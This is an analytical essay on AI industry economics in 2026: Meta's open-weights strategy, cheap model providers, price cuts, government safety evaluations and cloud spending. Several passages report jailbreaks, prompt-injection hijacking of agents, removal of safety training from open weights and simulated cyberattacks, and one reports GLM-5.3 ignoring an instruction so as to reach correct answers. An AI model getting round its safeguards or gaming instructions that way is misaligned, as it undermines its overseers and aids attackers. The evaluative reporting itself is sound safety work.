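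Zuckerberg also writes that a lab will fall behind unless it lets its AI direct a substantial amount of computing power towards improving itself. He suggests that a system working on its own efficiency might get 100 times more intelligence out of each gigawatt, and could then command more intelligence than everyone else combined. He hopes nobody gains such a decisive advantage, so he wants Meta, like-minded labs and cloud companies to build enough computing capacity to keep pace on self-improvement while devoting most of it to what people ask for.

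So Meta seems to expect ordinary models to become cheap, but to fear that one later model might not. The expectation shows in what it sells. In November, Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) promoted its Muse Ember model on cost per task, claiming that it matches the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost. The fear shows in Meta's research and in its decision to keep Muse Wonder closed. Axios called the strategy a hedge, open enough to win over developers but closed where Meta thinks the biggest models give it an edge. The implication for safety is that Meta is still racing to build superintelligence, even though it seems to expect ordinary models to become commodities.

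### Could wide access make AI safer?

Zuckerberg told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization than I am about any of the specific risks". In his essay, he argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, he says that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

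The analogy holds best where attack and defence need the same skills and work at about the same speed, as when two lawyers argue in the same courtroom under the same rules. But a biological attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders need vaccines, factories and time. Zuckerberg partly accepts this. He wants governments to control dangerous physical materials and approve new medicines faster, and he says labs should keep reducing biological risks in their models. He also points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. That is somewhat reassuring about motives, but it is weaker evidence about people who had the motive and lacked the skill, which a capable model might supply.

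His evidence on cybersecurity is stronger. He argues that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people look for its flaws and fix them. He adds that companies handling recent security incidents, such as the one at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, a critic of the essay, partly agrees. He told Chan and Ortutay that shared access to open AI matters for protecting systems such as those used for voting. But he said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI that Meta designed, even if all of it were open.

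When a new model is good at finding software flaws, attackers will be able to use it for a time against systems that nobody has repaired yet. A lab with a closed model can give defenders access before everyone else, while publishing the weights gives everyone the model on the same day. Zuckerberg proposes that labs show governments unfinished versions of their models, so that engineers can strengthen critical systems before release. This could work with open weights too, provided the repairs are finished before the weights are published. It would do less for a small hospital or town council that is slow to install the repairs.

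Wide access also allows outside scrutiny. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, its rulebook for catastrophic risks, argues that open release lets the wider community inspect a model and test what it can do. Outside researchers can look inside an open model instead of only sending it questions, and they don't need Meta's permission to publish what they find. This helps people learn how models fail, but it is less useful for preventing harm from the model under study, since most of the inspection happens after release.

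Zuckerberg also applies the balance-of-power argument to the control of AI itself. He wants as many people and businesses as possible to have superintelligent agents with different goals, so that the agents compete with and check one another. He reasons that people will not hand sensitive tasks to agents that act against them, so if billions of people use and scrutinise these agents, developers will have solved the alignment problem, at least for individuals' interests. That conclusion is hasty, because wide use would show that people trust their agents, and an agent can earn trust on ordinary errands while still being dangerous in some rare situation. A billion agents running on one Muse model may also share its faults, which would make them poor checks on one another. Zuckerberg does say the balance would be better with several labs whose models have different values.

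Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, doubts that anyone can control such systems. He pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought it could control something far more capable. He wants governments to arrange a pause. Zuckerberg would reply that a powerful model is most dangerous when the lab that trained it keeps it to itself, because no comparable system can check it. That is an argument for broad access, which a free app might provide without releasing the weights. Meta did not publish the weights of its own strongest model.

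### What if an open release goes wrong?

Meta can withdraw a model from its own API or change it overnight, but it cannot withdraw copies that other people have downloaded. Zuckerberg's approach to biological risk is therefore poorly suited to open weights. He writes that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy", but if an open model caused the harm, Meta could only adjust the next one. He also says that people can easily upgrade open-source software to the most secure version, though someone who wants the dangerous version has no reason to upgrade.

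Users can also remove the safeguards. Safety training changes a model's weights so that it refuses certain requests, and anyone who holds the weights can change them again, for instance by training the model further on examples in which it complies. They can also run it without the filters and account checks that a company puts around its API. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for each token, and Meta says that two of Apple's desktop computers can run it together. If people ran it this way instead of in a data centre, no hosting company would be able to notice misuse.

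Meta responded by giving Muse Spark Open additional safety training, and it says that tests showed strong safeguards in the categories it measured. This training probably helps with casual misuse, and with developers who would never think of retraining the model. For a determined and skilled user, what the model can do without its safeguards is the more relevant measurement. The framework requires something close to this. Meta typically tests a version of the model from before it adds safety measures and uses the result to assign the level of risk. But an open release can rely less than a closed one on measures that Meta adds afterwards.

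Defenders of open weights also argue that one more release may add little harm. If Kimi K3 is already free to download and better at some coding tasks, a criminal gains little from Muse Spark Open. This is a good argument for releasing any single model that is no stronger than its open rivals. It is weaker as a general policy, because every lab can use it to justify matching the least cautious release so far, and it fails for the first open model to reach some dangerous ability. Meta describes Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open model, not the most capable anywhere, so the argument may well apply to this release, but it would not obviously apply to Muse Wonder.

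### Who decides whether Meta releases a model?

The second version of the framework, from April 2026, covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. Early in development, Meta estimates what a model will be able to do, considers whether it plans an open release, and compares the model with similar ones. It then tests the model for dangerous abilities. Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign a risk level, which determines the protections Meta must put in place before it can consider deployment. After adding protections, Meta assesses the remaining risk. Either executive can then approve the model or ask for more testing and stronger protections.

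The weakness in this arrangement is that Wang, the Chief AI Officer, is responsible for catching up with the frontier and also helps decide whether the model is safe enough to release. The finance chief warned him that the model had to be good, and the risk director works under him.

In August Zuckerberg announced a check from outside that chain of command. He wrote that nobody, including him, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence, and that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and would review whether each release meets them. This is a meaningful change on paper, because the April framework gave the board only general oversight of product and regulatory compliance. Zuckerberg clearly gives the board authority over the criteria, but he is vaguer about whether directors can stop a particular model. He also acknowledges that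 Meta is founder-controlled, and directors may hesitate to overrule the shareholder who controls the company.

The release of Muse Spark Open was an early test of the new rules. Meta said the model met the release thresholds in its framework, by then called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It published detailed results in a model card but said the full evaluation report would be "available soon". The April framework had promised such reports "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", and a prompt update if a change such as a move from closed to open release materially altered the risk assessment. A late report matters much more for open weights than for a closed model, where Meta can still act on what critics find. Once the weights are public, it is too late for outsiders to use the full report to argue against releasing them.

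More testing or stronger protections can delay a release, and Zuckerberg considers even a two-month lead very valuable. An executive who asks for them under the framework is therefore asking Meta to risk falling behind competitors.

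## How do low-price model providers compete, and what happens to safety work?

Meta can pay for open models out of its advertising revenue, but many of the companies that undercut the frontier labs have far less money. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models. Anthropic earned almost that much every day in the first half of 2026. A safety team that would be a minor expense for Anthropic would therefore be a serious one for Z.ai.

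### Who sells cheap models?

Some developers of cheap models are tied to other businesses. Alibaba rents out computing, so a cheap model can bring customers to its cloud, and Xiaomi makes most of its money from phones, appliances and cars. SpaceX now owns and backs xAI, and DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. Moonshot and the French company Mistral have less to fall back on if models earn nothing.

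In a joint report published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China argue that Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy describing the approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" to create lasting dependence on Chinese technology. The committees' chairmen want Congress to act against Chinese models. Losses alone don't prove a state plan, since OpenAI and Anthropic have also lost billions.

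Hosting companies download an open model, run it on their own or rented chips, and charge by the token. Together AI and Fireworks do this, as do large clouds such as Tencent Cloud, which sells access to MiniMax-M3, a model another Chinese company developed. A host doesn't pay for training, but neither do its rivals, and all of them can offer exactly the same weights, so hosting is the closest thing in AI to a pure commodity business. A host can earn a margin only by running the model more cheaply than its competitors, or by being faster or more reliable. Customers find speed and reliability hard to judge, which is partly why a Chinese government research academy recently studied these services, according to Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026).

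### How do providers cut the cost of an answer?

Most large open models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. Developers divide much of the model into blocks called experts, and a small component selects a few of them for each token. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, has 384 experts and uses eight at a time. Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token. Each parameter used requires roughly two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, so a token needs about 98 billion operations. A model of the same size that used all its parameters would need about 2.1 trillion, roughly 21 times as many.

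This reduces arithmetic but not memory use, because the next token may need different experts, so all 1.05 trillion parameters have to stay loaded. Storing the parameters at lower numerical precision reduces memory use. Mistral Large 4 would fill 2.1 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and half that at 8 bits, so the host needs fewer chips and moves less data for each answer. However, lowering the precision slightly rounds every parameter.

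A chip running a model spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. Batching lets it fetch them once and use them for many customers' requests together. Large batches matter more when a model is divided into experts, because each expert handles only some of the tokens. In Kimi K2 Thinking, each expert handles one token in 48 on average, so the host has to process 480 tokens at once to give each expert about ten. A host with many simultaneous customers can therefore run the same model more cheaply than a host with few, though its customers may wait a little longer for their answers.

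Caching matters most for agents. At each step, an agent sends the model the whole conversation so far, and a provider that has stored the calculations from earlier steps doesn't need to repeat them. DeepSeek V4 Pro originally cost $1.74 per million new input tokens and $0.0145 per million cached ones, 120 times less, according to the token prices used by CAISI (2026). For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, cached tokens were only ten times cheaper.

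Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, says that reading from the cache accounts for 96% to 99% of what coding agents spend on tokens. He therefore estimates that when Anthropic cut the cache price of its Fable model by 75% in September, the cost of using it fell by 70% to 75%. The saving is smaller for a job with more new input and output. For example, if a job uses 97 million cached tokens, 2 million new input tokens and 1 million output tokens, reading from the cache makes up only 58% of the bill at Fable's old prices, and the cut lowers the total by 44%, from $167 to about $94.

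In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calculated the cost of a simulated cyberattack that used 100 million tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, the attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's low price for cached input probably explains much of the difference, because a long attack sends the same conversation to the model repeatedly.

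A developer that copies another model's abilities through distillation doesn't have to recover the full cost of inventing them, and can charge less. The House committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. The White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable, although Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* notes that some AI experts are sceptical.

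### The price war of 2026

Chinese providers cut their prices first. DeepSeek released its small V4 Flash model in April and cut the price of V4 Pro by 75% in late May. In mid-June, Tencent Cloud halved its price for MiniMax-M3. *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (Global Times, 2026) cites an unnamed industry insider who said DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of the electricity used to generate tokens. If so, those prices left little to pay for chips or training.

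That month, OpenAI was considering drastic price cuts of its own and expected Anthropic to do the same, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. OpenAI believed it could better afford a price war because it had secured computing at far lower prices than those then available. It launched GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 per million input tokens at the end of June and cut the price by 80% five weeks later. Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro without the cut, judging by OpenAI's own chart of model quality against cost per task, which Woolf reproduces.

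Anthropic and OpenAI then responded mainly to each other. In August, Anthropic made the launch discount on Claude Sonnet 5 permanent, and OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol by about 20% for three months. On 22 September, both labs released cheaper models within hours of each other. The prices below come from Woolf.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
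|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 | $6 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, discounted | $4 | $20 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |

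By then OpenAI's cheapest model cost about the same as DeepSeek's. A job with 3 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens would cost 80 cents on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 70 cents on DeepSeek's V4 Flash at its launch price.

Both labs said they were passing on savings from greater efficiency. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 takes less computing to serve than Opus 5, and OpenAI credited better caching and inference. These explanations are plausible for new models but less convincing for the July cut, when OpenAI reduced the price of a five-week-old model to a fifth of what it had been. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, said in *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) that the labs were reducing their own ability to profit from AI. The September releases were the first since both labs had called for slower development of the most advanced models. Neither release was a major step up in capability, so the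 labs could keep competing hard on price without openly contradicting that call.

Competition has barely let up since then. Woolf calls GPT-6 Sol a dud, and OpenAI replaced it after a week with GPT-6.1 Sol, which has the same input and output prices but half the cache price. On Vercel's gateway, the average cost per token has fallen to 43% of its April level, but total spending has risen. UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September* reports that token spending among Ramp's customers grew by 42% in July, only 1.5% in August and September, and 8.9% in the month to 23 October. It also relays a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's potential valuation fell from $2 trillion at the start of October to $1.2–1.3 trillion. Price competition may have contributed to that fall, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

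Some Chinese developers have moved upmarket. The Chinese academy's study found that the average domestic price roughly doubled, from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, still less than an eighth of the average abroad. Part of that rise may reflect a shift to larger models. In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion parameters and reportedly costs a fifth as much as OpenAI's top model, GPT-6 Astra, and about half as much as Opus 5.5. If those ratios apply to list prices, K3.1 Pro costs about $2 for input and $10 for output, the same as GPT-6 Sol. The House committee also says that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Companies that adopted these models for their low prices may have to pay more later.

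### What do cheap developers check before release?

CAISI found that Z.ai published coding results when it released GLM-5.2 in June, but none for cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to attacks on agents. Buyers of a coding model compare coding scores, so a small company has a reason to measure those first. Even these scores can overstate a model's ability. DeepSeek's technical report made V4 Pro look about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI's tests put it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

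Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August Z.ai warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. It published the model's scores on two cyber benchmarks and worked with vetted security partners before releasing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Waiting two weeks is a real disadvantage in a market where OpenAI replaces a model after seven days.

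The delay does not seem to have produced strong safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques defeated the released model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the security company Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 put up little resistance. The model refused none of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

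Irregular also told GLM-5.3 not to output code reproduced from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. A company that tests a cheap model only on whether its answers are correct would miss this problem.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in stages, offering access on 16 July and promising the weights by 27 July. The American and British institutes published their first assessment on 23 July, so outside testers had a chance to warn people before anyone could download the model, but only four days before.

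### What did government testers find?

CAISI's first large evaluation of cheap Chinese models, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found serious weaknesses in the DeepSeek models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those using American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safety training, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

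GLM-5.2 did much better in CAISI's tests in July 2026. The testers hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, using the best of 31 publicly known attacks, but never hijacked it. It also held out longer than other open models against an automated system that kept improving its attacks, though not as long as the closed American models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

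Defenders also build exploits to find out how dangerous a flaw is, so some of this willingness to help may be deliberate. CAISI's comparison also favours closed models in one respect. It tested the American models with their developers' extra filters but tested GLM-5.2 without any, because a company that downloads the weights gets none. The results describe what a buyer faces fairly well, but they don't show how much of the gap comes from safety training.

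*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured what Kimi K3 could do rather than how often it refused. The testers gave it 41 recent flaws to exploit in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. They also had it attack a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table adds figures from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The testers switched off the American models' filters.

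| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for exploiting the 41 flaws | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying any of this work. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access. A real attack would be harder, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

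Cheap models are not far behind the frontier. In UK AISI's tests on 70 short cyber tasks and simulated networks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Safeguards rarely interfered with the tests. Defenders therefore have only a few months to prepare. By September, CAISI was calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model so far, as Fasano and colleagues reported. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also ranks it first among open models.

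CAISI has a political interest in these results. The head of its parent department used the 2025 evaluation to announce that "American AI dominates", and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index shows a steady gap between the United States and China, while CAISI finds a widening one. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the scores, and it reported that the model was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. The British institute also found weak safeguards. These evaluations covered DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, so they provide no evidence about Mistral or xAI.

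Cheap models may already have been misused in real attacks, not just simulations. Attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. The House committee cites public reports that the attackers used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. The committee's account does not establish whether an American model would have refused, or whether the attackers could have succeeded without AI.

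### Do cheaper methods weaken safety training?

Lower precision could affect safety without anyone noticing. Rounding changes almost every parameter slightly, including those that make the model refuse a request. A borderline refusal could turn into an answer, or the reverse, while the average score on a science test stays the same. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 at 8 bits because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. CAISI checked that rounding had not damaged the model by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on science and maths questions.

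This was a sensible check on capability, but CAISI ran its safeguard tests only on the rounded version, so they don't show whether rounding weakens refusals. To find out, a tester would have to send the same harmful requests to both versions and compare the refusal rates. A host that reduces precision further to save money would need to repeat the comparison, because results at 8 bits may not hold at 4.

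What a model learns through distillation depends on which answers its developer collects. A model trained on another's refusals can learn to refuse, but a developer that wants coding ability will mostly collect successful code. The new model would then learn to code without learning much of the caution. Distillation may also leave out dangerous skills. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 does worse at hacking than at other tasks. One possible reason is that American labs block many requests for help with hacking, so a developer copying their models would collect few good examples. If that is right, a closed lab's safeguards also slow the spread of the abilities they restrict.

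Outsiders can't easily separate the effects of distillation from those of a developer's other choices, because they rarely know what the training data contained. But GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking shows that an inexpensive open model can be robust in at least one respect. A closed lab can also cut prices without dropping protections. According to Nolan, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 with the same level of safeguards as the more expensive Fable 5.1, and said it had given the model its most rigorous alignment testing yet.

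### Who is responsible when another company hosts the model?

One company usually trains a closed model, filters requests, watches for misuse and bans customers who break the rules. If the model is open, its developer can train it, but only the company running it can do the rest. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that organisations running the model themselves must manage access, keep logs, monitor use and test for weaknesses. If they rent it from a host, the host is in the best position to do much of this.

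The developer's licence may place few conditions on the host. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model and disclaims the developer's liability. Moonshot's own licence for Kimi K3 also lets other companies run the model on their own machines, according to TechInformed.

A host may know little about the model it sells. NVIDIA's documentation page for Kimi K2 Thinking, *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, lists the training data as undisclosed. The host can still test the model's behaviour and add filters, but filters use computing power and sometimes block legitimate work. A customer who dislikes them can buy the same model from a less strict host. A host with a valuable reputation may be more willing to use filters anyway than one that competes only on price.

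Government tests don't yet show which hosts do this work. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that safeguard results might differ on Z.ai's API and those of other hosts, which it did not test. Buyers can therefore use its assessment to judge the model's weights but not a host's filters. Testing the same model through several hosts would provide that information and give hosts a reason to compete on safety as well as price.

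Even good filters work only on the host's own service. A banned customer can switch to another host or, with enough computing power, run the model privately. It also becomes harder to trace who is responsible for a model as people reuse its weights. The House committee warns that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The company that finally uses it may not know who trained it, and so can't check whether anyone has tested it.

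## What are cloud companies racing for if any model will do?

Microsoft's cloud customers choose AI models from a catalogue called Foundry, which grew from just over 1,800 models in January 2025 to more than 11,000 by mid-2026. As Sofi points out, Microsoft supplies the platform whichever model the customer picks. Small hosting companies sell little besides a model's answers, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google also sell the storage, databases and security software used with it. They compete to have enough data centres to run it all. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the 2026 capital spending of these three companies and Meta at more than $720 billion, nearly three times their 2024 spending.

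### How does a cloud company earn from someone else's model?

A cloud company that sells storage, databases and ordinary computing gains when cheaper models lead customers to use AI more. Suppose an insurer runs an assistant that handles a million claims a year, and pays 20 cents per claim for the model and 10 cents for those other services. If the model's price falls to 5 cents per claim and the insurer then uses the assistant for three million claims, its yearly spending on the model drops from $200,000 to $150,000, while its spending on the other services rises from $100,000 to $300,000.

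Satya Nadella described Azure in much the same way in his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said a lot of the margin would come from what surrounds the AI chips. He also expects customers to give each AI agent its own computer, identity and security controls, which would let Microsoft charge per agent as well as per employee.

He said one could argue both ways about whether model companies face a "winner's curse." But he thought that as long as several good models compete and some are open, a company that builds products can replace any lab that charges too much.

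In 2026 Nadella turned this view into advice for customers. The Free Press Journal's *You can never offload human learning* quotes his June post, in which he says a company should be able to replace a general-purpose model without losing the expertise it has built around that model. In July he argued that companies were "paying twice" for AI, because they gave the labs valuable data as well as money. In a second July post, he recommended using the right model for each task. ITPro's *‘We are now seeing MAI models outperform general-purpose frontier models’* describes the complaint about data as peculiar, because Microsoft's own products depend heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic.

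Nadella's advice is sensible, but it leaves out how hard it is to change clouds. Sofi notes that Britain's competition regulator concluded after a two-year investigation that technical barriers, software licences and fees for moving data out keep customers with their existing provider. The European Union's Data Act will ban those exit fees from January 2027. A company that follows Nadella's advice can drop OpenAI fairly easily, but may have to rebuild much of its system to leave Azure.

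### How neutral is Microsoft?

Microsoft launched seven in-house models under the name MAI in June 2026, and the text models are small by current standards. Constellation Research's *Why Microsoft AI's approach is right time, right place* lists a coding model with 5 billion parameters and a reasoning model with 35 billion. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* (2026) that these and later MAI models often cut the cost of the chips behind Microsoft's products by 50% to 90%. These are the company's own measurements, but savings are plausible when a small model replaces a large one on a narrow task.

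Custom chips give cloud companies another reason to train models. Nadella told Patel that a company designing its own chips needs its own model to run on them, because other developers already build for Nvidia's chips. So even a company that considers models a commodity may train its own.

Microsoft's neutrality has limits. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* (June 2026), Nadella confirmed that the deepest customisation Microsoft offers works only with its own MAI models, so a customer that wants a model trained closely on its own work has a reason to choose one of Microsoft's. Microsoft also competes with its cloud customers for scarce chips. In January 2026, Azure's growth fell just short of expectations after Microsoft gave more computing to its own products and research.

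Microsoft's contract with OpenAI has become more like an ordinary supply agreement. Microsoft announced in April 2026 that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will ‘Exploit’ Its New OpenAI Deal* (2026) reports that fixed dates and caps have replaced an earlier clause about what would happen if OpenAI reached AGI. The terms of Microsoft's main AI partnership therefore no longer depend on whether OpenAI reaches AGI, though as a major shareholder Microsoft would still gain if it did.

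The Effective Altruism Forum post *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* (2025) infers from his interview with Patel that he doesn't expect AGI. It quotes his warning that a single breakthrough could make a data centre built around one model design useless. But someone who expected AGI soon could give the same warning if he didn't know who would build it or how. Nadella also told Patel that Microsoft would pursue superintelligence with "high ambition". He budgets for that research's computing separately, as with any other research and development, and wants the rest of Microsoft's data-centre construction to follow customer demand.

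### Do Amazon, Google and Nvidia want the same thing?

Amazon's position is the closest to Microsoft's. Its Bedrock service sells access to models from many developers, including Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested. Amazon also trains its own models. It has the largest cloud business and the most to gain if the choice of model stops mattering. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

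Google sells Anthropic's Claude models through its cloud, and its DeepMind lab trains the competing Gemini models, so it stands to gain whichever customers prefer. The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, not far behind Azure's $33.2 billion. The cloud business matters more because, according to Finance.ua, Google's managers have acknowledged that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot don't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links.

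Nvidia sells chips to all of these companies and to the labs. It also releases open models, and anyone who uses them needs chips to run them. Patel suggested to Nadella that equipment is about 75% of a data centre's cost and that Nvidia keeps a 75% margin on it. If both figures were right and all the equipment came from Nvidia, about 56% of what a cloud company spends on a data centre would become Nvidia's gross profit. Nvidia does best when many companies race and none wins outright, since a single winner could bargain for lower prices or design its own chips.

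Nvidia also helps set the pace. Nadella said Nvidia had sped up the release of new chip generations, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, advised him to build as fast as physically possible. At its Atlanta site, Microsoft handed the equipment over for real work about 90 days after receiving it.

### Why does the race move to data centres?

A cloud company that can sell any model is still limited by how much computing it has. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that customers wanted more than Azure could supply, even after engineers had got extra capacity for Foundry from existing machines. 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) adds that prices per token for high-quality models were higher than the company had expected. Scarce computing can therefore be profitable even while individual models get cheaper.

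Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collects the companies' spending plans as of October.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Cloud revenue, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $46 billion | –$33.5 billion |
| Google (Alphabet) | $195–205 billion | $30.7 billion | –$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $33.2 billion (Azure only) | $18.6 billion |
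| Meta | $135–145 billion | – | –$2.1 billion |

Meta's presence in the table shows that a company doesn't have to rent out computing to join this race. Microsoft is the only one of the four that had cash left after its investments. It cut its plan by $5 billion in October, but Fitzgerald attributes this to late deliveries of capacity from other companies, not to weaker demand. Martin (2026), in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*, thinks investors worry more about how companies pay for construction than about whether customers will come.

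Microsoft's history shows how hard it is for one company to slow the race. In the second half of 2024 it gave up some data-centre sites it had planned to lease. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Nadella that Google, Meta, Amazon and Oracle took them. Patel had expected Microsoft to have 12 to 13 gigawatts of capacity by 2028, but he cut his forecast to about nine and a half. He also expected Oracle, then a fifth of Microsoft's size in this business, to overtake it by the end of 2027.

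Nadella said he had wanted a different mix of locations and customers, and did not want to host only one lab. He added that he didn't have to try to match his rivals' capacity figures. One might hope for such restraint from a company that doesn't expect a decisive prize. But others built on the sites anyway, and by June 2026 Stratechery's interviewer was asking Nadella whether he had invested too little.

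### What does an empty cluster cost?

A company that spends $10 billion on a cluster of chips and writes it off evenly over five years has a cost of $2 billion a year, whether or not anyone uses the cluster. Suppose customers would pay $4 billion a year for all of its capacity, and running it full would cost another $400 million a year for electricity and upkeep. If both amounts are proportional to use, a half-full cluster brings in $2 billion, costs $200 million to run and loses $200 million after the write-off. At 90% full, it makes a profit of $1.24 billion. Once the cluster is built, the owner is better off filling idle capacity with any customer who pays more than the running cost.

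Speed matters even more if newer chips push down what customers will pay for old ones. If the price falls by 30% a year, a full cluster earns $4 billion in its first year and only $960 million in its fifth, for a total of about $11.1 billion over the five years. Leaving it empty for the first year would lose 36% of that revenue, compared with a fifth if prices held steady.

The real sums are much larger. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about three-quarters of it on short-lived assets, which Exame's *Microsoft lucra US$ 36,6 bi e investe quase metade da receita* (2026) describes as mainly processors and AI chips. Written off over five years, those assets would cost Microsoft about $6.8 billion a year.

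Microsoft has tried to limit the danger. Nadella told Patel that he didn't want to be stuck with four or five years of depreciation on one generation of chips, so he spreads purchases over several. Suleyman says the small MAI model trained for Excel can run on Nvidia's older A100 and H100 chips, which keeps them useful after the largest models have moved to newer ones. Microsoft's customers have also signed contracts worth $677 billion, and Exame reports that about 30% of that should become revenue within a year.

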